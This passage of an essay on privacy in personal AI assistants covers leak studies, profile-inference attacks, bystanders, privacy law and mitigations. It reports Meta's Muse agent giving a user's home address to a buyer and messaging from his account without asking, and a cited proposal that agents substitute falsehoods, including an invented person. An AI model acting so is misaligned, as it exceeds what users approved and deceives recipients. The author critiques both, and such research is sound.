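| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The "guessed" columns show how often the reader's first guess named the trait, minus how often it named the same trait for a user without those records. An instruction not to overshare nearly eliminated outright statements in three of the models, but hints remained. With that instruction, removing the condition's name from the user's records made almost no difference for GPT-6.1 Sol (20.6% compared with 21.0%), because it could still work out what someone with the condition would need.

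The figures overstate the risk from a single email, because each case had five replies and counted as a leak if any one of them revealed the trait. The reader was also a model instructed to look for secrets, while most travel coordinators are only trying to book a room. A reply that said "diabetic" counted as stating the trait, but replies that mentioned carrying insulin on board or said the user keeps kosher counted only as hints. Some of the gap between the columns therefore comes from hints that almost any reader would understand.

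Many of the hints came from considerate accommodations that nobody had asked the models to make. A diabetic user might be glad of the fridge, but Huang and colleagues point out that the assistant could have asked whether the room had one without mentioning medicine. The message to Sam has a similar problem even if it leaves out Northfield. If Sam knows the user's office is ten minutes from the restaurant, an arrival time of 7:25 suggests the user has been somewhere else.

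### Rebuilding the hidden profile

A single hint about a user may be ambiguous, but someone who deals with the user's assistant repeatedly can combine many hints. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied what an outsider can infer this way, such as a collaborator or a business that the assistant contacts for its user. The outsider can't see the assistant's memory and never asks about it, but makes ordinary requests and observes what the assistant chooses on its own. For example, an assistant that keeps choosing vegetarian food when nobody has specified a diet is probably working for a vegetarian.

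On standard tests, the attack scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 means recovering every fact in the hidden profile and adding no false ones. The best existing method scored 0.10. The researchers also tested the attack on three commercial memory services, using invented users and facts that each service was known to have stored. With at most three requests per user, it recovered about half of the facts, and about half of its output was correct.

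An outsider who gets half of a profile right is still far from having a complete one, and can't easily tell which half is right. But the result undermines the common reassurance that an assistant is private if nobody else can read its memory. A preference is useful only if it changes what the assistant does, and other people can see some of what it does. Filtering the assistant's replies left much of the information recoverable, and stronger controls also made the assistant less useful.

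### Sam, who agreed to nothing

To work out which Sam the user means, the assistant reads messages from both Sams. Besides suggesting restaurants, the friend's messages might say that Sam can't afford the expensive one, has stopped drinking, or would rather not sit near the door because of something that happened last time. The user chose to connect the mailbox, but the assistant didn't ask Sam for permission. Sam is a bystander, someone whose data the assistant reads only because they dealt with its user.

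Anyone who knows where the user is that evening also knows where Sam is, because the calendar puts them both at the same restaurant at seven. Farzanehfar and colleagues list earlier research that predicted who people's friends are from location data, without any calendar.

The phone study shows how often inferences extend beyond the user. About 24% of the conclusions that Radway and colleagues collected concerned "the user or someone close to them", nearly 10% concerned family or a relationship, and 2% concerned a child. (One conclusion could fall into several groups.) One participant confirmed a conclusion that the user or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. Another objected to a conclusion about addiction recovery because friends might not want anyone to know.

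The model also mistook facts about other people for facts about the participant. This accounted for about 12% of the errors that participants explained. The model attributed a husband's income to one participant, and inferred from a photo of another's daughter beside a horse that the participant rode horses. An assistant that read Sam's messages about giving up alcohol might likewise stop suggesting bars to the user.

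Sam can't avoid this by refusing to use an assistant. Suppose 5% of people connect their mail to one company's assistant, and Sam corresponds with 100 people. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them has connected their mail is about 0.6% (0.95^100). The company could in principle combine what several users' mailboxes contain about Sam, though nothing in these studies suggests that any company does. Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of exposure. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with indirect inference of personal traits, the category where it puts inferences about bystanders.

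### Who learns what

How much this matters depends partly on who gets the information. On the evening of the stalled train, different parties could learn quite different things.

| Who | What they can see | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's provider | Whatever the assistant reads and remembers, unless the design prevents it | The trip to Northfield, the interview, and the contents of Sam's messages |
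| A map service the assistant calls | The requests it receives | That someone wants to get from the stalled train to a certain restaurant by seven |
| Sam | The message | That the user is late, and anything the wording suggests |
| Someone watching the network | Which services the user's device contacts, and when | That the user contacted an assistant and perhaps a map service |

The provider can infer by far the most, because it can combine the streams. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what combining adds. An agent carried out one task in each of four areas (travel, health, shopping and career learning) for each of 1,000 invented people, using real tools from 25 servers. Language models then tried to guess 17 facts about each person from the agent's tool requests and their results, without seeing any conversation.

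The guesses were right 18% of the time with no record, 26% with the record of one task, and 33% with the records of all four tasks linked to the same person. A single server sees only the requests sent to it, which would usually reveal less than the record of one task. Only 35 of 16,000 guesses at highly specific identifiers were right.

An improvement of 8 to 15 percentage points is modest, and the tasks were probably more revealing than ordinary errands because the researchers wrote them to suit each person's profile. But four tasks is perhaps a morning's work for a busy assistant, and a platform that routes all the assistant's requests would handle thousands.

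An observer who sees only encrypted traffic learns the least, unless the user relies on specialised agents. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) grades how much the choice of agent reveals. Contacting an agent for studying the Quran points directly to Islam, and contacting one for breast cancer treatment points to that illness, but contacting a general medical agent suggests only that somebody may be unwell. Using one general-purpose assistant for everything hides this information from anyone watching the network, but gives all of it to one provider.

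Many users seem content with that trade. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort with the platform using an inference at 3.75 on average. Comfort fell to 2.58 when advertisers would use the same inferences, and to 2.34 when outside apps would use them to take actions. People felt they had made a bargain with the platform that didn't include these other companies.

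## When an assistant's watching is wrong: privacy theory and law

The ChatGPT users who trusted the platform but not its advertisers seem to have felt that the platform was working for them. Even if it is, its reading may still count as surveillance. The sociologist David Lyon, in *Surveillance Studies* (2007), defined surveillance as routine, systematic attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. An always-on assistant fits that definition, but so does a nurse on a hospital ward, so calling the watching surveillance doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

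People trust doctors and lawyers with secrets partly because the law forbids using those secrets against them. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for companies that hold personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such a company also owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests can conflict with its users'. An assistant might serve its user loyally on every errand while its provider used the records for something else. The assistant also has no duty of loyalty to Sam, whose messages it reads.

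### Privacy as control

Alan Westin, in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), described privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. On this view, an assistant may read a mailbox its user chose to connect, but reading something the user refused to share is wrong even if the user benefits. The columnist Jason Aten made a similar complaint, that Muse had based a rather good suggestion on messages he had not let it read. He and Meta both treat permission as decisive, but they disagree about the facts. Meta maintains that the feature is entirely opt-in and needs two separate permissions, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), while Aten says he gave neither.

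Permission is less helpful in another case Grantham-Philips describes. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb didn't know about any of this. He later traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted for his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him first.

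Robb formally had control and used it. Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that consent often fails in this way, because people must decide before they can know how a company will use or combine their data. An assistant makes the problem worse, since its user agrees at set-up to uses that nobody has thought of yet.

Defining privacy as control also does not clearly settle Sam's case. Sam chose to tell the user about giving up alcohol, and under Westin's definition Sam has a claim to decide who else finds out. But the user has a claim to decide what happens to their own mailbox. If Sam's claim always won, the user could not show the message to a spouse either, but Sam would lose all control once the message was sent if the user's claim always won.

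### Contextual integrity and the message to Sam

The General User Model's privacy audit took its questions from the theory of contextual integrity, which starts from how information normally moves in a particular setting. Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory in 2004 and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it moves, such as in confidence or under a court order). Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

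| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam texts the user | Sam | Sam | The user | Dinner plans; having stopped drinking | Confidence between friends |
| The assistant reads Sam's texts | Sam | The user | Possibly the provider | The same | The user's permission, without Sam's knowledge |
| The friend hears that the user is late | The user | The user, through the assistant | The friend | Arrival time | The user asked for it |
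| The manager hears about Northfield | The user | The user's assistant | The manager | Whereabouts; perhaps a job search | Missing, because job-seekers choose when to tell an employer |

The theory identifies Robb's problem more precisely than the idea of control does. Sellers often give buyers their address, so the recipient and the type of information were both normal. But sellers usually do this only once they have agreed to the sale and are expecting someone, and that condition was not met.

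The second row of the table is the difficult one, because it is unclear whether anyone new has received Sam's messages. If the assistant is only a tool, like the search box in a mail program, the user is in effect rereading old texts. But if the provider gets a copy, a company now has something Sam said in confidence.

OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages, released in August 2026, could do either. It lets ChatGPT search years of texts on a Mac. OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when a request calls for them, and does not index the user's history (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*). But if the user stores the ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, the relevant messages are stored there too and can inform ChatGPT's memory. Whether what Sam confided leaves the user's computer therefore depends on a storage setting that Sam can't see.

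The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that his contacts would "never be notified" if he installed the plugin, and compared it to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought that word a little too strong, because the feature is off by default and the user has to grant access. Richardson's point holds for the user, but less so for the contacts, who have no say in whether the feature is on.

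Contextual integrity depends on settled norms, and assistants are too new to have many. People who write to a chief executive expect a secretary to open the letter, but people who text a friend generally don't expect anyone else to read the message. If most people connected their messages to an assistant, that expectation would presumably change, and the assistant's reading would then be acceptable under a theory that only compared flows with current habits. Nissenbaum anticipated this problem, which she called the tyranny of convention, and proposed asking whether a new flow serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Checking two recent threads to find the right Sam arguably serves the friendship, but a permanent note about Sam's drinking is much harder to justify that way.

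### The combined record

Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) treats aggregation as a separate problem from collecting or disclosing information. People reveal small facts in different places and expect limits on what any one observer can know. Whoever combines those facts learns things that nobody revealed, as with the train ticket, the free afternoon and the CV that together point to an interview. Krause and Horvitz express the same idea mathematically when they assume that each added fact reduces privacy more than the last. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a compiled criminal record even though the separate entries were public somewhere.

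This is hard to apply to a personal assistant because users want their assistant to combine information. An assistant that couldn't connect a calendar entry with a text message would be of little use, and a spouse connects such things all the time without wronging anyone, so aggregation can't be wrong by itself.

In an earlier book, *The Digital Person* (2004), Solove thought that Kafka's *The Trial* described the danger of databases better than Orwell's Big Brother, because the worst of it is that other people make decisions from a file that its subject can't see or correct. An assistant that lets users read and edit its memory avoids part of this problem, but this doesn't help Sam, who is described in somebody else's account. If the assistant wrongly records that Sam has a drinking problem, the note may affect which invitations Sam gets. I expect this to be rare, but Sam would have little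 chance of finding out.

### How being watched changes people

Neil Richards, in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), argued that people who think someone is watching them read, think or talk in private will avoid new or unpopular ideas. Jonathon Penney found some evidence for this in 2016. Views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks publicised US government surveillance. But this is weak evidence about an assistant that people install because they like it, since Wikipedia's readers had not chosen the surveillance, couldn't switch it off, and might reasonably have feared it.

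Julie Cohen's argument in *What Privacy Is For* (2013) applies better to a well-meaning assistant. She holds that people need some room to work out what they think and want, without a system constantly adjusting things to fit what it already knows about them. Suppose the user on the stalled train went to the interview mostly out of curiosity. An assistant that noticed the interview might start showing vacancies, tidy up the CV and keep an afternoon free for a second interview. Each step would be helpful, but together they would push the user towards a decision the user hadn't made.

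A good friend might do the same. Cohen's claim is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what the user would have wanted without the assistant. Her argument is most convincing for proactive assistance, which arrives before the user has formed a request. It is a weak objection to an assistant that reads two message threads because the user asked it to contact Sam.

Watching can change bystanders' behaviour only if they know about it. Sam may stop confiding in the user by text after learning that the user's assistant reads everything, but will otherwise write as freely as before. If changed behaviour were the only harm, reading Sam's messages secretly would therefore be harmless. Richards avoids this conclusion by treating secret surveillance as illegitimate in itself, so the objection again depends on whether Sam knew and gave permission.

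### If only a machine is reading

Richard Posner, then a federal judge, defended the opposite view in a 2005 *Washington Post* article about intelligence agencies. He argued that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient. He added that letting computers sift the data first keeps most of it away from human readers.

The argument is stronger for a personal assistant than it was for an intelligence agency, because the assistant searches a mailbox on behalf of the mailbox's owner. Spam filters already process every incoming message, and few people feel intruded on. The software doesn't gossip about Sam or judge Sam, and many people would rather have a program find their test results than ask a colleague to look. I think Posner is right about the case where the program picks the right Sam, keeps nothing and shows nothing to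 anyone, because it is hard to name a harm to the user or Sam.

Actual assistants often don't meet those conditions, including the condition that no human reads the user's data. O'Shei (2026), in *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*, reports that Google's support pages now advise people with personal accounts not to connect Gmail or Drive to Gemini if those services hold confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google had promised in 2023 that human reviewers would never see such material. Gemini may answer a casual question by retrieving nothing, a summary or the full text of an email, so users can't easily predict what might reach a reviewer. Google's contracts with business customers still rule out human review. The exact scope of the change is uncertain because O'Shei's report, published on a personal blog, relies on a GitHub repository that tracks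 the support pages. Even so, a promise that one company can withdraw is weak support for the argument.

The machine can also act on information about a person. A stranger turned up at Robb's house, and no Meta employee had to read his address for that to happen. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), Ryan Calo distinguished the unpleasant sense of being observed from the use of information against a person, and pointed out that the second can happen without any human looking.

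Finally, an assistant that watches only for its owner's benefit can still harm other people. Suppose Sam is selling the user a bicycle and has mentioned in old messages being short of money. An assistant negotiating for the user could open with a low offer because it has read those messages. The user would pay less, and Sam would be worse off because of something Sam said in confidence, even though no person had looked at the messages to set the offer.

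### What users accept

In *Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control Away from the User?* (2003), Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey asked 23 people to keep diaries about imagined mobile phone services. Some services let users set everything themselves, some detected a change and left the decision to the user, and some acted on their own. Participants felt less in control of the services that sensed their situation but preferred them to the ones they had to set up by hand. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that people will accept a good deal of autonomy in a service as long as its usefulness outweighs the loss of control. However, the services were imaginary, so participants judged them without having experienced any harm they might cause, such as embarrassment.

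*Autonomy Matters* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to current assistants. In the study, 450 people supplied real personal information and then let an agent speak for them in a group chat, either a weekly work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. One version of the agent used their information regardless of what they wanted kept private, another used only what they were willing to share, and a third used none. The study also varied whether the agent sent every message without asking, asked before every message, or asked only when it detected something sensitive.

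When the agent used personal information without regard to people's preferences, they were more concerned about privacy, trusted the agent less and were less willing to use it. When it respected those preferences, their concern and trust were about the same as with no personal information, and their willingness to use it was highest. This suggests that people object less to an assistant knowing things than to its repeating them to the wrong audience, roughly as contextual integrity predicts.

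Careless personalisation had milder bad effects when the agent asked only about sensitive messages than when it asked about every message. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the selective questions made people feel more in control. But people who feel in control may not be well protected. In Yan's experiment with standing permission rules, people themselves approved most of the unwanted actions. Selective questions also work only if the agent recognises what is sensitive, and it could miss Northfield because it looks like any other place name.

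Monteiro and colleagues showed users what a model could infer from their own ChatGPT histories. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, and users tended to want them corrected or removed. Others were accurate, but users wanted them hidden or thought the system should not know them. Even users who reported strong general privacy concerns were mostly comfortable with the provider making such inferences.

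The participants all used ChatGPT regularly, so the sample excluded people who avoid it over privacy concerns. None of these three studies asked the other people whose information an assistant handles. Users' comfort can justify what an assistant does with their own information, but not what it does with other people's.

### European law and open-ended assistants

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers Sam, at least in principle. It protects anyone whose personal data an organisation processes, whether or not they are a customer.

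The regulation doesn't apply to people acting for purely personal or household reasons, so a user who has an assistant text a friend about dinner has no duties under it. This exemption is narrow. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that a home security camera fell outside it because the camera also filmed the street. The message to the manager might fall outside it too if the user sent it for work. The regulation's preamble says the exemption doesn't extend to companies that provide the means for household processing, so Meta or OpenAI isn't exempt even when the user is.

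Those companies may collect data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes, a rule called purpose limitation. European regulators advised in 2013 that a phrase such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague, and "helping with whatever comes up" seems no less vague. A direct request such as "tell Sam I'll be late" largely solves the problem because it gives the assistant a fairly specific purpose. Proactive assistance is harder to fit into the law because the assistant has to read the user's data before it can tell whether there is anything to do.

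Data minimisation then limits the company to data necessary for its purpose, so a broad enough purpose would defeat the limit. If the purpose is to anticipate everything a person might need, almost any data looks necessary. The Court of Justice has resisted this reasoning. In 2023 it held that Meta could justify personalised content as part of its contract with users only if the processing was objectively indispensable to the service, which the court doubted. In 2024 it held that minimisation prevents a social network from using all the personal data it holds for advertising without limits on time or type. Both cases concerned a social network, and an assistant has a better claim to need personal data. Still, a provider would struggle to call a location stream necessary if removing it barely changed the assistant's guesses.

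Consent is the obvious legal basis for connecting a mailbox. It must be specific, informed and freely given, and the user must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Data about health, religion, politics or sexuality generally needs explicit consent or another special justification. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that this stricter rule also covers data that reveals such facts only indirectly, and a good part of any mailbox is data of this kind.

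The user can't consent on Sam's behalf. Regulators met this problem earlier with apps that read people's bank accounts and so see whom they pay. In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, called the people on the other side of those payments "silent parties". A company could process their data based on its legitimate interest in providing the service, but could not then use the data for other purposes. The same approach would let an assistant read Sam's texts to find the right Sam, but would count against training a model on them or building a profile of Sam. If information about Sam's drinking amounts to health data, a legitimate interest is not enough, because health is one of the special categories of data that the law protects more strictly. On a strict reading, almost any assistant that reads private mail regularly breaks this rule. Regulators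 have not enforced it that way against ordinary email software, which processes the same messages.

Regulators' recent statements on agents mostly apply these existing duties. In *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (January 2026), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office held organisations responsible for ensuring that the agents they develop or deploy comply with data protection law. It warned against setting overly broad purposes to allow for open-ended tasks, and against giving agents more personal information than a task needs. In February, Spain's regulator issued guidance that dealt at length with what agents retain in memory, and the Dutch regulator advised people not to run OpenClaw and similar experimental agents on machines that hold sensitive data.

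These are warnings and guidance, not rulings, so they do not settle how specific an assistant's purpose must be. Apple may change what agents can read before any regulator does. Grantham-Philips reports that in October 2026 Apple announced new controls for its Mac operating system because agents could reach mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

### Disconnecting Instinct

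Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company, disconnected the assistant Instinct from her Google account, but three hours later it summarised her email. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records her account. Instinct had kept copies of her messages to search later. The last stored email dated from before she disconnected, so there is no confirmation that Instinct still had access to Gmail.

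On that evidence, the off switch worked but did less than she expected. It stopped Instinct from collecting new mail, but not from using the mail it already had. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) treats revoking access and deleting collected data separately. Users can revoke access to Google by telling the agent or changing a setting. To delete what Instinct has already collected, they can request deletion or delete their Instinct account.

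Under the GDPR, which also applies to companies outside Europe that offer services to people there, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. But the company must stop relying on that consent, and the user can have the data erased unless there is another legal ground for keeping it. Storing a searchable copy and summarising it both count as processing, so a provider that relied on consent alone would have had no legal basis for the summary.

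How much data there is to erase depends on how the assistant connects to it. According to Mistral's *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?*, some of its connectors, such as those for email and calendars, fetch data only on request and need no lasting copy, so no index remains after the user disconnects them. Anthropic stores the mail Claude retrieves with the chat that used it, and deleting the chat deletes the mail. Grantham-Philips reports that turning off memory sharing between ChatGPT and OpenAI's dots does not automatically delete what a dot has already received.

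Copies of the original messages are the easiest to delete. The assistant may also have written notes from them or mentioned their contents in other conversations, and a note that the user is looking for a new job can remain after the email that prompted it is deleted. Models trained on a user's data are even harder to change. Instinct's opt-out from training applies only to the future, does not cover data flagged for safety review, and lets the company keep using models it has already trained. The company says it never trains on data received directly from Google Workspace, so Vo's Gmail should not have been used to train a model that way.

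A provider could reasonably want to keep some copies, because someone who disconnects a mailbox for a week's holiday might be annoyed to find that the assistant had forgotten everything. As with the two Sams, the provider can ask. A question during disconnection, such as "Do you also want me to delete the mail I've already copied, and my notes on it?", would settle what Vo meant in a few seconds.

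### When the government wants the record

A government may demand whatever a company keeps. For decades, American courts gave little constitutional protection to records that people had handed to a company. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records, and in 1979 that they have none in the numbers they dial.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this rule. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held 5–4 that this was a Fourth Amendment search, which generally requires a warrant. It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

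The Court largely answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which directs a company to identify the phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Six of the nine justices held that obtaining just a few hours of location data is a search, which was the central issue according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The civil liberties group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called it the Court's first decision on digital surveillance since *Carpenter*.

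The reasoning matters for assistants because Okello Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history, much as a user chooses to connect a mailbox. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties in the relevant sense "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no such expectation of privacy. The dissenters expected "seismic" consequences for the Fourth Amendment, according to CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026).

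*Chatrie* concerned location data, and a federal appeals court had already held in 2010 that police need a warrant for the contents of email. An assistant's conclusions, such as a note that its user is probably looking for another job, are neither location data nor the contents of email. Kagan's reasoning seems to extend to them, particularly if using an assistant becomes ordinary, but the ruling doesn't settle the point.

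Police who need a warrant can still get the data. Where they once had to approach a phone company, a mail provider and a bank, they could get much of the same information from one assistant's provider. They might ask it to identify everyone whose assistant had noted a trip to Northfield on a certain Thursday. It is still uncertain how broad such a request can be, because the majority in *Chatrie*, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, left the lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant was valid.

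Private lawsuits can also reach stored data. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. The duty to keep newly deleted conversations lasted until late September, so OpenAI may have kept conversations that users deleted during those months.

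Sam has the least protection here. American courts treat Fourth Amendment rights as personal, so Sam generally couldn't challenge a search of the user's account, even if police found Sam's messages there and used them against Sam. An encrypted app might not help. Walsh described copies on an AI company's servers as a possible "side door" around encryption, because investigators who can't get a conversation from Apple could ask the AI company for its copy.

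## Getting the same accuracy with less exposure

An assistant can limit what others receive at several points between the sensor and the outgoing message, and each point protects against different parties. A picture that was never taken can't reach anyone. Investigators can't get data from an AI company that never received it. A check on outgoing messages can keep a secret from the recipient, but not from the provider whose servers run the check.

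### Sensing less

Smart glasses that offer help unprompted need a view of what the wearer sees, but filming all day drains the battery. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses low-power sensors to control the camera. Motion, location and sound sensors stay on, while the camera normally takes one picture a minute. When the wearer moves or comes near somewhere like a shop or a station, the camera takes one every five seconds. A model then judges from the pictures and other data whether the wearer needs help, and if not, the camera can slow down again. An hour at a desk might produce 60 pictures, compared with 3,600 at one a second.

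Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life and marked when they would have welcomed help. ProAgent timed its offers up to 27.7% more accurately than rival systems, and its rate of unwanted offers was up to 20.5% lower. It took 14% fewer pictures than the best rival and used about a quarter as many tokens as an earlier design by the same team. It raised hourly battery use by 4.2% on the phone and 12.1% on the glasses compared with idling. Most of the rivals also filmed intermittently, so these results don't show how much accuracy constant filming would add.

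Yang and colleagues chose ProAgent's always-on sensors because they use little power, but these sensors can still reveal a lot. ProAgent tracks location continuously and turns conversations into text, and either record could expose more than a picture of a desk. The camera also takes pictures more often in shops and restaurants, where there are more bystanders. The team suggests using lights or sounds to warn people nearby and running the system on the user's own devices.

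On a phone, an assistant can follow what the user does in apps without capturing the screen. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants this way on a simulated phone called PARE. For example, the assistant learns that the user opened Messages and searched for Sam, but gets no image of the conversation. By contrast, the General User Model's audit blocks an observation only after a model has transcribed the screen.

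Nathani and colleagues call this a natural privacy boundary, but the assistant still sees a lot. It receives the full text of notifications, even where the simulated user sees only a preview, and it can read the contents of every app in the task. The best models looked things up about 20 times per task. The user therefore avoids exposing whatever happens to be on the screen, but still exposes anything the assistant looks up. The best models succeeded in 42% of runs. The study didn't include an assistant that could see the screen, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost without that access.

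### Filtering before the model sees the data

AirGapAgent, which Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed in 2024, is an early example of filtering a user's data before an assistant gets it. One model selects the data that the task requires. A second model, which communicates with outsiders, receives only that data. If a restaurant's booking system sends a false claim of a medical emergency and requests the user's health records, the second model can't reveal them because it didn't receive them. MemGate also keeps irrelevant material from the model, though its main purpose is to prevent mistakes.

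If both models run on the provider's servers, the provider still gets everything. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) puts the filter on the user's own device. To learn what the filter could remove without making the answers worse, the researchers took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time, and had another model score the answers.

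The effect depended on what the user wanted. When the user asked the assistant to carry out a task, removing information about relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points, while removing health information raised it by 0.19. These points have no natural unit, and some of the averages may come from only a few prompts. But the contrast fits a request like "tell Sam I'll be late", where the assistant needs to know who Sam is but not why the user was in Northfield.

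Liu and colleagues also removed statements in pairs. If ΔR(A) is the change in score from removing statement A, the interaction between A and B is

I = ΔR(A, B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B)).

A positive value suggests that the two statements overlap, so losing both does less damage than the two separate losses added together. Overlap also means that hiding only one of them is ineffective. A prompt that calls the user a student still reveals that they study, even if it no longer mentions studying, and hiding the trip to Northfield achieves little if the prompt still includes the train ticket.

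The filter, a small model called Veilmind-4B, finds the sensitive statements in a prompt. It then keeps, removes or replaces each one and sends the edited prompt to the remote model. When the answer comes back, the filter restores the personal details on the device. It has one setting that favours privacy and another that favours useful answers.

| Setting | Result on 200 prompts |
|---|---|
| Favouring privacy | 40.5% of sensitive statements still reached the remote model |
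| Favouring usefulness | 86.8% of answers were at least as good as with the original prompt |

A user can't have both results at once. Even the stricter setting let through two in five sensitive statements, partly because the filter often failed to recognise them as sensitive. The filter reduces what the remote provider learns about the user's private life but is far from hiding it.

### Checking before anything goes out

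PrivacyChecker, described in Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, works later, when the agent is about to send something. It has the model list each piece of information with the five parameters of contextual integrity, including whom the information concerns and who would receive it. The model marks each piece "allow" or "withhold" with a reason, and applies any standing rules, such as never giving out a phone number. The agent then writes its message without the withheld information.

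On a standard test, the check cut GPT-4o's leaks from 33% to 8%. Microsoft also tested OpenAI's o3 model with working tools such as Gmail. Leaks fell from 24.3% to 6.7% in tasks with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% in tasks with three. The unchecked agent already had a general instruction to be discreet, so the structured check prevented leaks that the instruction alone did not.

An agent can also avoid leaks by leaving out information the recipient needs. Microsoft reports that PrivacyChecker preserved the agent's ability to finish tasks but gives no completion rates. In a related method, the model reasons about what to share before it answers. This cut one small model's leak rate from 47.9% to 28.8% but lowered its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. Further training restored its helpfulness and kept most of the privacy gain. The other three models lost little or no helpfulness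 from the reasoning step, though one leaked slightly more.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure. In the study, 599 people judged whether agents' messages leaked something private or omitted something relevant, and their judgements were used to guide the language models that scored new messages. The table shows what happened in 200 test scenarios when the agent was told to protect privacy.

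| Model | Messages that leaked | Messages that omitted something relevant | Messages that did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% | 63.2% → 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% | 57.9% → 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% → 30.3% | 36.1% → 32.6% | 37.3% → 47.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% → 62.9% | 49.4% → 50.4% | 18.9% → 17.3% |

The researchers kept only scenarios in which agents had leaked, so these rates exaggerate how often agents leak in ordinary use. The instruction helped all the large models, although about half of Opus's improvement on leaks came with new omissions elsewhere. It did nothing useful for Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a personal device. For small models, training worked better than the instruction. After Tamber and colleagues trained one with the human judgements, it leaked in 28.6% of scenarios, down from 56.1%,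 and omitted slightly less. Another version, trained with a reward that ignored omissions, leaked about as often but omitted something in 62.4% of scenarios.

### Giving Sam just enough

A message can also leave out so much that the recipient asks for more. Sam might reply "where are you?", and the assistant would then need an answer. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested replies in 792 scenarios with seven models. The agent either omitted the private fact, described it more vaguely, or replaced it with a plausible falsehood. A simulated recipient then asked two ordinary follow-up questions, and another model tried to guess the private fact.

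After the follow-ups, exact guesses rose most for vague answers, by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for omissions and 3.9 for falsehoods. A vague answer narrows the possibilities and suggests that there is something to hide. Falsehoods also kept 98.5% of the usefulness of unprotected replies, while omissions kept 86.6%.

In tests by Xiao and colleagues, omission leaked less overall than substituting a falsehood with all seven models, even after the follow-ups. On a scale where 1 means the guesser recovered everything, omission averaged about 0.16 and substitution 0.22. Xiao and colleagues still conclude that substitution gives the best balance of privacy and usefulness. Its advantage is that the recipient is more satisfied with the reply.

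It's also a lie, though Xiao and colleagues call it "disclosure management" and compare it to telling a manager about a "personal appointment" instead of a therapy session. The comparison is weak because a therapy session really is a personal appointment, whereas their proposed message about attending a training session would be false. They would limit the practice to facts about the user, and exclude medical, legal and safety matters where the recipient needs the truth. But one of their examples isn't limited to facts about the user. When the user's partner asks about a colleague's disciplinary case, the agent replies that the case involved a different man, whom it has made up.

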